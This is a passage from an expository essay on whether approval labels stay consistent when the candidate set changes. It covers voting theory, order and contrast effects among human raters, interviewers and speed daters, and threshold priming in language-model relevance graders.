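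C is a good winner, since majorities prefer C to each of the others. C's win also suggests that Saari and Van Newenhizen's range of possible results overstates how unpredictable informed voters would be. But the order below the winner is not consistent, because A leads B by 6 to 5 while C is in the race but loses to B by 9 to 6 if C withdraws.

### When the order of presentation matters

Someone who labels documents for pay has little reason to care which of them wins, so the strategic argument doesn't apply to her. But she may still judge each document against the ones she has just read. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) study a simple model of this in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*. Each rater has a ranking of the candidates and an absolute standard of acceptability. She sees the candidates one at a time and approves a candidate only if it is acceptable and she prefers it to all the earlier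 ones. She can't withdraw an approval.

In the example, two raters prefer a to b, three prefer b to a, and all five find both acceptable. The last row of the table adds a third order of presentation.

| | Two raters who prefer a | Three raters who prefer b | Approval count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees her favourite first | a | b | a 2, b 3 |
| Everyone sees a first | a | a and b | a 5, b 3 |
| Everyone sees b first | a and b | b | a 2, b 5 |

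A candidate that everyone finds acceptable gets everyone's approval if it comes first. Raters judge later candidates more strictly, so their ballots may not be sincere. For example, a rater who ranks x above y above z, and who sees them in the order z, x, y, approves z and x but not y, even though she prefers y to z.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule anchor-proof if the winners never depend on the order of presentation. They prove that only constant rules, which pick the same winners whatever the ballots are, are anchor-proof. The proof starts from two sets of ballots that give different winners and changes one into the other, one rater at a time. The winners must change at some step, so some rater can alter the result by switching between two ballots. If those two ballots have no candidate in common, the proof combines them into a larger ballot. The combined ballot must give a different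 result from at least one of the two, so there is always a pair of overlapping ballots that give different results.

Presentation order alone can make this rater switch between the two ballots. Suppose she finds every candidate acceptable and her favourite is on both ballots. If she sees the candidates on one ballot from worst to best, ending with her favourite, and then sees the rest, she approves everything up to her favourite and nothing afterwards. The same ranking can therefore produce either ballot. One biased rater is enough for the theorem, even if all the others are immune.

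The theorem is about the worst case, and some groups are safe. If one candidate has more first places than any other, approval counting elects it in every order of presentation exactly when its first places outnumber the raters who find any one rival acceptable. In the example above, b has three first places, but all five raters find a acceptable, so the order matters. Groups whose members each find only one candidate acceptable are also safe. But if every rater accepts the same two or more candidates, as can happen when several candidates are good, approval counting is never safe.

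A second group of results concerns an organizer who chooses the order in which raters see the candidates to get the outcome she wants. If she knows nothing about the raters' preferences, no order is sure to be at least as good for her as every other. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove this for approval counting and for any other rule that meets two unanimity conditions. If she knows how many raters find each candidate acceptable, or how many rank each one first, she can sometimes find such an order. Keeping preferences secret protects raters only from an organizer who refuses to gamble. An organizer who suspects that the raters find all the candidates acceptable can show everyone her favourite first, and if she is right, it will win or tie.

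This model and the average cut-off give opposite predictions about weak candidates. In the sequential model, an unacceptable candidate has no effect on the others, because anything acceptable is better than it. Adding a strong candidate, however, can reverse the group's ranking of two others. Suppose three raters rank the candidates D, A, B from best to worst, and two rank them B, D, A. All five find every candidate acceptable and see D first, then A, then B. The first three raters approve only D, and the other two approve D and B, so B leads A by 2 to 0. Without D, all five approve A and only two also approve B, so A leads by 5 to 2. An experiment could distinguish the two models by adding a candidate that nobody finds acceptable.

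### What a random order would fix

An obvious remedy is to show each rater the candidates in a random order. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou doubt that this suits elections, where voters may object to seeing different ballots. They also argue that a procedure may need to be fair every time, not just on average. Both objections are weaker for a platform that collects labels from many people, and randomizing would at least stop one candidate from always having the advantage of coming first.

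However, it would not make the group's order consistent. In the model, a rater approves her k-th choice, if it is acceptable, only when it comes before all k − 1 candidates she prefers to it. In a random order the chance of this is 1/k, so on average her favourite gets 1 approval, her second choice 1/2 and her third 1/3. When the five raters choose between a and b, b gets an expected 4 approvals and a gets 3.5, which agrees with the majority.

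But this is now a way of scoring rankings, like the Borda count with different points, and it has the same weakness. Suppose two raters rank A, C, B and three rank C, B, A, and all find everything acceptable. The expected counts are 4 for C, 3 for A and about 2.2 for B. If C is missing, they are 4 for B and 3.5 for A, so removing C puts B ahead of A. Randomizing spreads the effect of presentation evenly over the candidates, but each candidate's count still depends on which others are in the set. With many raters the actual counts would settle near these averages, so collecting more labels would make the reversal more certain.

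### Instructions to approve the best few

Some organizers deliberately set a relative cut-off by asking each rater to approve the k best candidates, a format known as k-approval. Procaccia and Shah, in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, give the example of EteRNA, an online game in which players design RNA molecules. Each player approves up to eight designs, and a laboratory makes the ones with the most approvals. San Francisco, Chicago and New York have used k-approval for participatory budgeting. Approving k candidates takes less effort than ranking them all, and a rater who can't identify the best candidate may still choose a top few that include it.

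Fixing k also resolves the complaint about indeterminacy, because each ranking now allows only one ballot. Lenient raters can't approve more candidates than strict ones. But the labels must then change with the set. With k = 1, raters just name a favourite, and a minor candidate can change the winner, as the Republican primary in the first section showed.

Larger values of k have the same problem. Suppose three raters rank C, D, B, A and two rank A, D, B, C, and each approves her top two. A leads B by 2 to 0. If C drops out, the first three raters approve D and B, and B leads A by 3 to 2. The instruction causes the reversal, since all five raters followed it exactly and none acted strategically.

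Procaccia and Shah ask whether counting approvals is the best way to use k-approval labels when there is a true ranking. They assume that each rater's ranking is a noisy copy of the true one, and that rankings further from the truth are less likely. If distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, the candidates with the most approvals are exactly those most likely to be the best. This can fail for four other measures of distance. In one of their examples, five raters approve {b, c}, {b, c}, {a, d}, {a, b} and {a, c}. Candidates a, b and c have three approvals each, but under three of those four measures a is less likely to be the best than b or c.

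Counting misses this because it ignores which candidates raters approved together. Procaccia and Shah found that counting was usually almost as accurate as the optimal method on real data, so the loss is probably small in practice. Still, their example gives a reason to let other candidates affect how two candidates are ranked, which consistency rules out. If a true ranking exists, an organizer may reasonably prefer a slightly more accurate estimate of it to a consistent one.

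### A zero that raters share

An absolute cut-off avoids all of these reversals, but it requires raters to have a standard that does not depend on the set. *Approval as an Intrinsic Part of Preference* (Sanver, 2009) makes this assumption explicit. Arrow's framework uses only each person's ranking. Sanver adds a line between "good" and "bad" that means the same for everyone, which amounts to a common zero on each person's scale of value. This is much weaker than assuming that one rater's 10 equals another's, because distances from zero still cannot be compared between people.

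With the zero in place, each voter has only one truthful ballot, and Sanver says that the debate over indeterminacy "vanishes". It vanishes only because he assumes what Saari and Van Newenhizen denied. His proof that adding a losing candidate never changes the winners of an approval vote also relies on an assumption, namely that every voter approves the same existing candidates before and after the addition. The theorem doesn't apply if the new candidate moves any voter's line between good and bad.

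Some settings already supply a zero. Sanver mentions matching, where people choose partners and each can compare a possible partner with staying unmatched. That comparison doesn't depend on who else is available. An employer who would rather leave a post empty than hire a certain applicant has a similar reason to reject her, however bad the other applicants are. The zero is much harder to locate when judging whether an essay is good.

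Even with a shared zero, some rules that use approvals are inconsistent across candidate sets. This can happen when a rule also uses rankings to recover the preferences that approval labels leave out. One such rule considers the candidates approved by at least half the voters and picks the one that beats each of the others by majority. If there is none because the majorities form a cycle, it picks the most approved candidate in the cycle. In Sanver's example, all three voters approve b, two approve a, and two prefer a to b, so a wins. When a third candidate, x, enters and creates a cycle, the rule picks b, although no voter has changed her approval or ranking of a and b.

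Sanver's assumption is stronger than consistency requires. Each rater's cut-off has to stay fixed, but different raters can have different cut-offs. Suppose the three raters who like A best approve only what they value above 7, and the other two approve everything above 1. Then A leads B by 5 to 2, with or without C. If the two groups exchange cut-offs, B leads A by 5 to 3, again with or without C. Both orders are consistent, but they are opposite, only because different raters are strict. The common zero would allow us to say that an approval means the same from one rater as from another.

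## Experiments on whether raters keep the same cut-off

Approval counts are certain to stay consistent only if raters keep the same cut-offs when the other candidates change. An experiment can test this by showing raters the same candidate alongside different alternatives and checking whether its label changes.

### When clear cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments of this kind, all with Harvard students and yes-or-no labels. In the first, each student saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key marked "blue" or "not blue". The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For about half the students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the rest, this share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%.

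Students who saw a steady mix labelled the last 200 dots just as they had labelled the first 200, so people can keep the same cut-off when the mix doesn't change. When blue dots became rare, students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In the dot experiments, the labels changed mainly in the middle of the range, and bluer dots still got more "blue" labels than purpler ones.

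In the experiment closest to approval labelling, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board. Each read 240 short proposals and pressed "approve" or "reject". The experimenters had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical using scores from a separate group of online raters. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them that it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones, while students who saw a steady mix did not.

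A cut-off set at the average would have the same effect, since removing poor candidates raises the average. The result fits less well with the model in which a rater compares each candidate only with the best so far, because the students had seen plenty of clearly ethical proposals before the mix changed. However, the total number of proposals was fixed, so fewer unethical ones meant more of the others, and we can't tell which of these two changes made students stricter.

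The table lists all seven experiments. The coefficients compare each group with students who saw a steady mix.

| Students | Items each student judged | What changed | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | 12.5 |
| 39 | 1,000 dots | The same, with a warning | 21.7 |
| 91 | 800 dots | The same, with no instruction | 22.0 |
| | | With an instruction to be consistent | 27.8 |
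| | | With the instruction and a bonus | 15.3 |
| 37 | 800 dots | Blue dots fell gradually | 15.9 |
| | | Blue dots fell suddenly | 15.3 |
| 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | −8.1 |
| 48 | 800 faces | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 4.8 |
| 84 | 240 proposals | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | 5.1 |

The coefficients come from a statistical model of the labels. They measure how much the effect of an item's colour (or threat, or ethics) on its label changed over the session, not how far the cut-off moved. If the cut-off only slid along the colour range, the curve relating colour to labels would move sideways without becoming steeper, and the coefficient would be zero. The charts show the curve moving, but Levari and colleagues do not report how far.

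In the second experiment, the experimenters told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, and the shift still occurred. In the third, they told some students to label a dot the same way if they saw it again, and offered some of those students a chance at a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. The shift occurred in all three groups. The coefficient was about 30% lower with the instruction and bonus than with neither, but it was highest with the instruction alone. Given what the coefficient measures, this doesn't show that payment reduced the shift by 30%. A small chance of winning $10 is a weak incentive, and a larger one might do more.

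### Where the effect disappears or reverses

Later work suggests the effect is less general than the seven experiments imply. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, review evidence that the effect occurs when people judge the size of women's bodies but not of men's. They also cite a 2022 study by Levari in which it shrank or vanished when the rarer category came to include more extreme cases.

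The psychologist Allen Parducci's range–frequency theory explains why extreme cases might matter. According to the theory, people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by its rank among all the items they have seen. If a rater weights position and rank equally, a candidate worth 5 in a set that runs from 0 to 10, with half of the others below it, scores 0.5 on each and 0.5 overall. If weak candidates become rarer, so that only 30% of the others are below it, but the range stays the same, its overall score drops to 0.4. A rater who approves everything above 0.45 will now reject it. But if the remaining weak candidates include one worth −7, its position score rises to about 0.7, and its overall score returns to about 0.5.

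In some tasks the cut-off moves the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching images for a target miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. Raters who behaved like this would approve more ambiguous proposals when unethical ones became rare.

One possible reason for the difference is feedback. Somebody who learns the right answer after each judgement can make fewer mistakes by leaning towards the common category. Albrecht and Spektor found this tendency in a small neural network that had a memory for recent items and was trained on the correct labels. In a test where 161 of 999 items were rare, the network misclassified 39% of the rare items but almost none of the common ones. Approval raters seldom get such feedback, and there may be no right answer to give them, so they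 are more like Levari's students. Still, an organizer who knows only that the mix has changed can't be sure which way the cut-off will move.

### Threshold priming

Companies and researchers who test search engines need assessors to judge whether documents answer a query. An assessor's judgement of one document may depend on the quality of the documents before it, an effect known as threshold priming. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Scholer and colleagues (2013) in which human assessors who began with documents of low relevance scored later documents higher than those who began with moderately or highly relevant ones.

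Chen, Liu and colleagues then tested four language models on ten search queries, using a collection of passages with official relevance grades from 0 to 3. A model received a query with a batch of passages and had to grade them all. Each batch began with four or eight passages, either all of official grade 3 or all of grade 0, and ended with four or eight target passages of grade 2. The same targets appeared once after grade 3 passages and once after grade 0 passages. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each query with newly drawn passages.

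The table shows the target passages' average grade over the ten queries. A model that ignored the opening would give the same grades after either one.

| | Four opening, four target: strong opening | Weak opening | Eight opening, eight target: strong opening | Weak opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
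| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

GPT-4o's grades moved by 0.6 to 0.8 points on a scale that spans only 3 points. The larger Llama model showed the effect only in the shortest batches. With four opening and eight target passages, the opening made no significant difference to its grades, and in the longest batches the effect was slightly reversed (p = 0.049). The abstract's claim that the effect appeared regardless of the model and combination is therefore too strong. All four models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

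These experiments used grades rather than approval labels, but they come close to testing a change in the candidate set. A model reads the whole batch before it writes any grades, so the two versions of a batch are two candidate sets with the same target items, and only the other items differ.

Changing the other passages in a batch did not shift all grades equally. In the shortest batches, GPT-4o gave passages about durable medical equipment an average of 1.03 after a strong opening and 2.09 after a weak one. For passages about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, the averages were 1.37 and 1.21. The ventilation passages scored higher than the equipment passages after strong openings and lower after weak ones. Nobody needs to rank passages that answer different queries, but if shifts are equally uneven among answers to the same query, they could reverse a ranking that people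 use.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling models to imitate a personality. They used ten prompts, one each for high and low levels of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They tested these on GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, in eight set-ups that varied batch length and the targets' official grade. For each prompt, they counted the set-ups in which the gap between grades after strong and weak openings was smaller than with no personality prompt.

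High agreeableness reduced the gap in all eight set-ups for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism reduced it in six of the eight for every model. These counts don't show how much the gap shrank, and the personalities may not be the cause. With the smaller Llama model, every prompt, including those describing opposite personalities, reduced the gap in at least half of the set-ups, so perhaps almost any extra instruction would have helped. Chen, Fang and colleagues also didn't test whether the grades were accurate. A model could have no gap and still grade inaccurately, for example by giving every passage a 2.

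### Approval ballots in the laboratory

*Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 104 online participants voted in elections and earned money according to who won. Each participant saw five candidates, the votes each had received so far, and how much she would earn if each won. In one election, the candidates were worth 25, 10, 5, 1 and 0 cents. She could approve as many candidates as she liked. Everyone voted in elections with one winner, and then 50 participants voted in elections with two winners and 54 in elections with three.

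A candidate counts as acceptable here if its victory would earn the participant anything. With one winner, 34% of ballots approved every acceptable candidate and 51% approved only the best few acceptable candidates. With two winners the figures were 34% and 44%, and with three they were 46% and 34%.

Voters therefore seem more willing to approve every acceptable candidate when there are more places to fill. But part of this effect may come from the design. In two of the elections, exactly three candidates were acceptable, so with three winners, a voter who approved one candidate for each place would also approve every acceptable candidate. In the two elections with four acceptable candidates, only 8% to 10% of three-winner ballots approved all four, while 62% approved three candidates. Some voters may also have thought, reasonably, that a candidate worth 1 cent was not worth approving.

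In another election, participants would lose a dollar if one of the candidates won. With one place to fill, 38% of participants approved one candidate. With two places, 40% approved two, and with three places, 54% approved three. Many participants seem to have based the number of candidates they approved on the number of places, rather than on whether each candidate was good enough. This is a relative cut-off, much like an instruction to approve the best k, although changing the number of places is not the same as changing the candidate set.

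In elections with one winner, only 26% of ballots maximized the participant's expected earnings, as the theory of strategic voting recommends, compared with 38% with two winners and 50% with three. Participants also mostly failed to adjust their ballots when more votes were to come. The best strategy requires voters to move their cut-offs in response to the candidates' chances of winning, but most of these voters didn't calculate it, even with money at stake.

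In *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2020), Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues fit a model to ballots from what appear to be the same participants, since the payments and group sizes match. The model multiplies a candidate's worth to a voter by its apparent chance of winning, and predicts that she will approve it if the result exceeds her own threshold. They fit the model to five of a voter's ballots and used it to predict a sixth. It was right 58% of the time with one winner and 68% with two or three. A rule that voters approve as many candidates as there are winners was right 23%, 31% and 58% of the time with one, two and three winners respectively.

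This result gives only limited support for a stable cut-off. The threshold applies to value multiplied by the chance of winning, and that chance depends on how many votes the rivals have. The researchers also fitted a separate threshold for each number of winners, so they did not test whether voters keep the same threshold when the number of winners changes.

In an earlier experiment by Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2019), reported in *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, 129 undergraduates voted for imaginary payoffs. Only about 12% of their ballots approved every candidate with a positive value. The students approved an average of 1.75 candidates when there were two winners and 2.17 when there were three.

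Two of the elections in that experiment differed only in the value of candidate C, which was 0 in the first and 0.01 in the second. A, B and E were worth 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 in both. Among the 63 students who elected three winners, 13 approved exactly A, B and E in the first election and 12 did in the second. Among the 66 who elected two, 10 did in the first and only 2 in the second, though another 4 approved those three and C in the second. The trivial change in C's value may have affected some labels on the other candidates, but the numbers are small and C was on the list both times.

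### When a moving cut-off changes the order

A label can change without changing the group's order. In the laboratory elections, every voter in a given election had the same payoffs. If all voters prefer E to B, every sincere ballot that approves B also approves E, so B can never get more approvals than E. The same is true whenever raters agree on the order of two candidates and each rater judges both under one cut-off. The preferred candidate's lead can shrink to a tie but can't reverse, no matter how far each rater's cut-off moves.

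When raters disagree about the order of the candidates, even a shift in the cut-off that is the same for everyone can reverse the group's order. If the cut-off rises, each candidate loses the approvals of the raters who value it between the old level and the new one. In the first section, B led A with a cut-off of 5 but lost with a cut-off of 7 because three raters value B at 6 and nobody values A between 5 and 7.

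For each candidate, we can draw a curve that gives the share of raters who value it above each possible cut-off. A common shift reverses the order of two candidates if one curve is higher at the old cut-off and the other is higher at the new one, which can't happen if the same curve is higher everywhere. The curves are likely to cross when one candidate divides opinion and the other is mildly acceptable to almost everyone, like A and B in the example. A stricter cut-off then removes more approvals from the mildly acceptable candidate.

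Another kind of reversal can occur without any disagreement, when raters judge one candidate among strong companions and another among weak ones, and so apply different cut-offs to the two. In the shortest batches, GPT-4o gave passages of the same official grade an average of 1.08 after strong openings and 1.67 after weak ones. A passage that was better by half a grade could therefore score lower if it was in the stronger batch. This seems the most likely way for threshold priming to cause reversals in practice, because raters who label large collections have to work in batches. Giving both candidates to the same raters in the same batch would prevent it.

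None of these experiments directly tests how often the group's order reverses. A direct test would ask the same raters to approve or disapprove of the same target items in randomly chosen sets, and count how often two targets change places. Raters would have to disagree about the order of the targets, because otherwise a reversal could only come from inconsistent judgement. They would also need to label some unchanged sets twice, because two candidates with similar counts will sometimes swap places by chance. The students in Levari's experiments gave yes-or-no labels, but the analysis covered how labels changed, not the order of particular items. Chen, Liu and colleagues showed the same passages alongside different ones, but all their targets had the same official grade, so there was no correct order to reverse.

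### Ways to hold the cut-off still

Levari's experiments give little reason to rely on warning people or asking them to be consistent. Neuroscience News' *The Problem with Solving Problems* (2018) quotes one of the researchers as saying that nobody yet knew what could prevent the shift. But the students had no definition of blue or of an ethical proposal to refer to, and telling raters to be consistent doesn't help much if they can't remember their earlier cut-off.

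Written criteria might give raters a fixed cut-off. Levari and colleagues observe that the meaning of "ripe" should depend on what other fruit is available, but the meaning of "felony" should not depend on what other crimes occur. A law can define a felony without mentioning other crimes.

The only evidence here on written criteria comes from language models, and it is discouraging. Chen, Liu and colleagues defined each grade in their prompt. A passage was to get 0 if it had nothing to do with the query, 1 if it seemed related but didn't answer it, and 3 if it was wholly about the query and contained the exact answer. None of these definitions mentions the other passages, yet the models' grades still depended on those passages. The definitions may have reduced the effect, but we can't tell because no model graded the passages without them. People may also follow criteria better than these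 models did, particularly criteria about specific facts, such as whether a proposal involves deceiving anyone.

Another possible remedy is to include the same reference examples in every rater's batches. Labels stayed steady in Levari's control groups, which suggests that a stable mix helps. None of the experiments above tests this remedy, but we can work out what it would do if raters used the average as their cut-off. With that cut-off in the previous section, B led A 5 to 3 but trailed 2 to 3 after C was removed. Suppose each set also contains nine reference candidates, which every rater values at 5 on average.

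| | Cut-off with C | Cut-off without C |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three raters (A 10, B 6, C 0) | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Each of two raters (A 2, B 10, C 3) | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The three raters now approve B with or without C, because 6 is above their cut-off in both cases. B leads A by 5 to 3 in both sets, so the order is consistent. The references work by making C a smaller part of the average.

But if the references were worth 7 on average, the three raters' cut-offs would be about 6.6 with C and 7.2 without it. They would reject B both times, and A would win by 3 to 2. The order would again be consistent, but reversed. In a close case, then, the winner can depend on how good the reference examples are that an organizer chooses to steady the cut-off.

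## Field records of accept-or-reject decisions

The raters in those experiments had little to lose by being inconsistent. Interviewers who decide whether a student gets a grant or a graduate gets a job might try harder to keep a steady cut-off. Researchers can test this with the interviewers' records if each interviewer meets a nearly random set of candidates.

### Interviews for grants and jobs

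*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) analyses two sets of accept-or-reject decisions. The first comes from a study grant funded by the German government. About 48 first-year students attend each two-day workshop, where eight interviewers each see twelve of them, one at a time. Students receive ID numbers more or less at random, and a fixed timetable matches the numbers to interviewers and time slots. The second set comes from a consulting company, where an interviewer typically sees three applicants in a day. The company's personnel department assigns applicants to interviewers, and statistical checks found no sign that it grouped or ordered them by quality. Neither organization sets a daily quota, so an interviewer can vote yes on everybody or on nobody.

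Radbruch and Schiprowski estimate a candidate's quality by averaging the two ratings the candidate received from other assessors, since true quality is unknown. In the table, a "better" candidate scores one standard deviation higher on this measure, and the effects on ratings are also in standard deviations.

| | Study grant | Consulting company |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 29,466 | 8,423 |
| Ratings that count as a yes | 8 or more out of 10 | 3 out of 3 |
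| Share of yes votes | 37% | 31% |
| Effect of a better previous candidate on the rating | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Effect of being a better candidate | +0.35 | +0.23 |
| Change in the chance of a yes after a yes | −6 points | −13 points |

In the grant interviews, a better predecessor lowers a candidate's rating by about 0.16 points on the ten-point scale. That is small, but it is a quarter of what the candidate would gain by being better herself, and at the consulting company the fraction is half. In the grant interviews, the average candidate elsewhere in the sequence has about a third of the previous candidate's influence. Even candidates interviewed later lower the ratings of earlier ones, probably because interviewers can revise their ratings at the end.

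The effect also influences the final decisions. A student needs at least two yes votes and 23 points from three assessors to win the grant, and 25% succeed. Each additional yes vote for one of the two people interviewed just before her lowers her chance by about 4 percentage points. At the company, where 29% of candidates get an offer, the chance falls by 6 to 7 percentage points.

The contrast effect was just as strong among interviewers who had done many workshops or had taken a two-day training course. In early 2023, workshop organizers began to cover the effect, and ways to counteract it, in their briefings. This made no detectable difference, and the data rule out a reduction of half or more. A warning was not enough for Levari's students either, although the one in the workshop briefings was brief. Breaks seem to work better. In the grant interviews, the effect was about half as large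 after a break of an hour or more, and close to zero after an overnight break.

### From changed votes to a changed order

In the grant data, a gap of 6 points means that about 3% of votes change. Compared with interviewers who ignored the previous candidate, these interviewers would vote yes about 2 points more often after a no and 4 points less often after a yes. The 3% is the average of these two differences, weighted by how often each case occurs. The same calculation gives about 6% for the company. Radbruch and Schiprowski estimate the share separately by candidate quality and find 2% to 5% for the grant and up to 10% for the company, with more changes among stronger candidates.

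These are changes in single labels. The records can't show how often two candidates would swap ranks in an approval count, because the same interviewers would have to judge both candidates, and two interviewers who assess the same person almost never both assess another.

After an interviewer votes yes, the next student drops by an average of 0.4 places in that interviewer's ranking of the twelve. Moving the cut-off equally for everyone would not change the ranking, so interviewers must be holding some candidates to a stricter standard than others in the same set. Two candidates can then change places in the group's ranking even when all raters agree on their order, because the earlier guarantee against this assumed one cut-off for both.

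Suppose 100 interviewers all meet D, C and A in that order, and B later. They reject D and approve C, and B leads A by 40 approvals to 37. If C withdraws, A comes straight after D, the rejected candidate. On the grant estimate, A would gain about 6 approvals and lead B by 43 to 40, since B still follows the same candidate as before. The estimate is an average, so A might gain more or less, and C's absence might slightly raise everybody's ratings. But the example shows why it is risky to give all raters the same order.

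If many interviewers each met the candidates in a different random order, C would come just before A about as often as just before B, and most of the preceding candidate's effect would cancel out. But in Radbruch and Schiprowski's simulations, both organizations would need about ten interviews per candidate, instead of three assessments, to halve that effect on final decisions. Ordering candidates so that successive ones have little in common would take less work, and Radbruch and Schiprowski estimate it would weaken the effect on grant votes by about 40%.

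### Speed dating

Speed dating produces labels that are very close to approval labels. Ray Fisman, an economist who ran such events near Columbia University, described the procedure in Slate. Each man and woman talked for four minutes, then the men moved on to the next woman. After each date, everyone decided whether they wanted to see that partner again. Participants could say yes to more than one partner and did not have to rank them.

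Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, studied 7,684 decisions by 474 speed daters and found that they were less likely to say yes after meeting someone attractive. Almost all of the effect came from men. Only recent partners mattered, which is hard to explain by a limit on the number of yeses or by gradual learning about who was in the room. The effect weakened as the evening went on and was close to zero for people who went speed dating every week. Regular practice seems to have helped daters, though it did not help interviewers.

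The effect was also roughly linear, so an unattractive predecessor helped a candidate about as much as an attractive one hurt. This is evidence against the model in which a rater compares each candidate only with the best so far, because in that model a weak candidate never affects a later one. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, who proposed the model, cite the interview study as the closest evidence for it, but that study doesn't fit the model well either. In the interviews, the most recent candidate had the most influence, and later candidates could lower earlier ratings. A cut-off based on an average weighted toward the most recent candidate would fit both studies better.

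The men's rotation could turn this bias into a biased count. If the men always move in the same direction, they all meet the women in the same circular order. Every man then goes straight from the most attractive woman to the woman at the next table, except the man who starts at that next table. The woman there would lose approvals from many of the men, and collecting labels from more men would not correct this. Giving each man a different order would spread the loss over all the women.

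Even then, candidates might not lose approvals equally. Bhargava and Fisman found the strongest contrast effect for partners of moderate attractiveness, presumably because more of the decisions about them are close. A widely acceptable candidate could therefore lose more approvals than a divisive one, as with any stricter cut-off, even when candidates appear in random order.

Decisions can depend on the number of candidates as well as their quality. *Gender Differences in Mate Selection* (Fisman, Iyengar and colleagues, 2006) reports that women in the Columbia experiment became much more selective in larger groups. A woman would behave this way if she wanted roughly the same number of second dates whatever the group's size, much as if she had been told to approve the best k candidates. Men's standards stayed steady as the group grew, but the last partner they had met influenced their decisions.

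Krämer (2018), in *Context Dependence in Speed Dating*, reports that daters gave a quality less weight when partners varied more widely on it. This can reverse a single rater's order, which a moving cut-off alone cannot do. Suppose A scores 8 for looks and 4 for wit, and B scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, A leads by 12 to 11. If a better-looking third person widens the range of looks and the rater then gives looks half the weight, B leads by 8.5 to 8. An absolute cut-off on the total would not prevent this reversal, because the totals have changed.

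### Contrast or the gambler's fallacy

A rater may also react to her own last decision instead of to the last candidate. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied more than a million decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups, a decision in one direction made the opposite decision more likely in the next case, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases.

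The gambler's fallacy is the mistaken belief that independent events should alternate. In a 2015 presentation by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, a typical imagined sequence of 21 coin flips never has more than two heads or tails in a row. The real sequence shown with it has a run of five heads and a run of five tails. Likewise, a judge who has just granted asylum may expect the next case to be weaker before she hears it, and that expectation may decide a close case. In a contrast effect, the judge has no particular expectation beforehand, but when she hears the second case, it seems weaker than it is because the first was strong.

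The two explanations predict different patterns, which Radbruch and Schiprowski looked for in their interview data.

| | If contrast is the cause | If a simple gambler's fallacy is the cause | Interview data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last candidate got a yes and was outstanding | Hurts the next candidate more than an ordinary yes | Same as an ordinary yes | Quality matters even after allowing for the vote |
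| The last two candidates both got a yes | The two effects simply add up | The second yes has a larger effect after the first | No sign of a larger effect |
| The last candidate was strong in one skill | Mainly lowers the next score for that skill | Lowers expectations of all skills | Clear for cognitive skills only |
| The last candidate was similar to this one | Stronger effect, because she comes to mind more easily | No difference | Stronger effect |

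Most of this evidence favours contrast, but the third row is weaker than Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest. A predecessor's cognitive ability lowered the next candidate's cognitive score almost three times as much as the predecessor's other abilities did (0.096 against 0.035). The difference was smaller for the non-cognitive score (0.065 against 0.035) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). A more elaborate gambler's fallacy, in which interviewers expect quality as well as votes to alternate, would also pass the test in the first row.

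Among judges, loan officers and umpires, the evidence points more towards the gambler's fallacy than contrast. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that the effect grew after longer runs of the same decision, which simple contrast does not predict. It was also stronger among less experienced decision-makers and when incentives for accuracy were weaker. But it was stronger for similar cases close together in time, as contrast would predict, so they don't rule contrast out entirely.

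Share prices make it easier to separate contrast effects from the gambler's fallacy. *A Tough Act to Follow* (2015) reports that investors found a company's earnings news less impressive if another company's news the day before had been good. If they had expected bad news to follow good, the price should have fallen in advance and then risen more, not less, when the news was good. So contrast effects can occur without the gambler's fallacy, at least among investors.

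The difference between the two explanations matters to an organizer when one candidate replaces another. Under the simple fallacy, C affects the next candidate only through C's label, so replacing a brilliant C with an adequate one has no effect on the next candidate if both get a yes. Under the contrast explanation, the same replacement helps the next candidate. Removing C can change the next candidate's label under either explanation.

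### Approval ballots alongside French elections

Voters usually see the whole list of candidates before marking their ballots, so the list should affect their choices more than the last candidate they saw. Antoinette Baujard, Herrade Igersheim, Jean-François Laslier and colleagues have studied approval ballots alongside real French elections. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite 2011 work by Baujard and Igersheim on how voting behaviour in French presidential elections depends on the electoral system. That dependence concerns the ballot format, but a test of consistency has to keep the format fixed and change the list of candidates.

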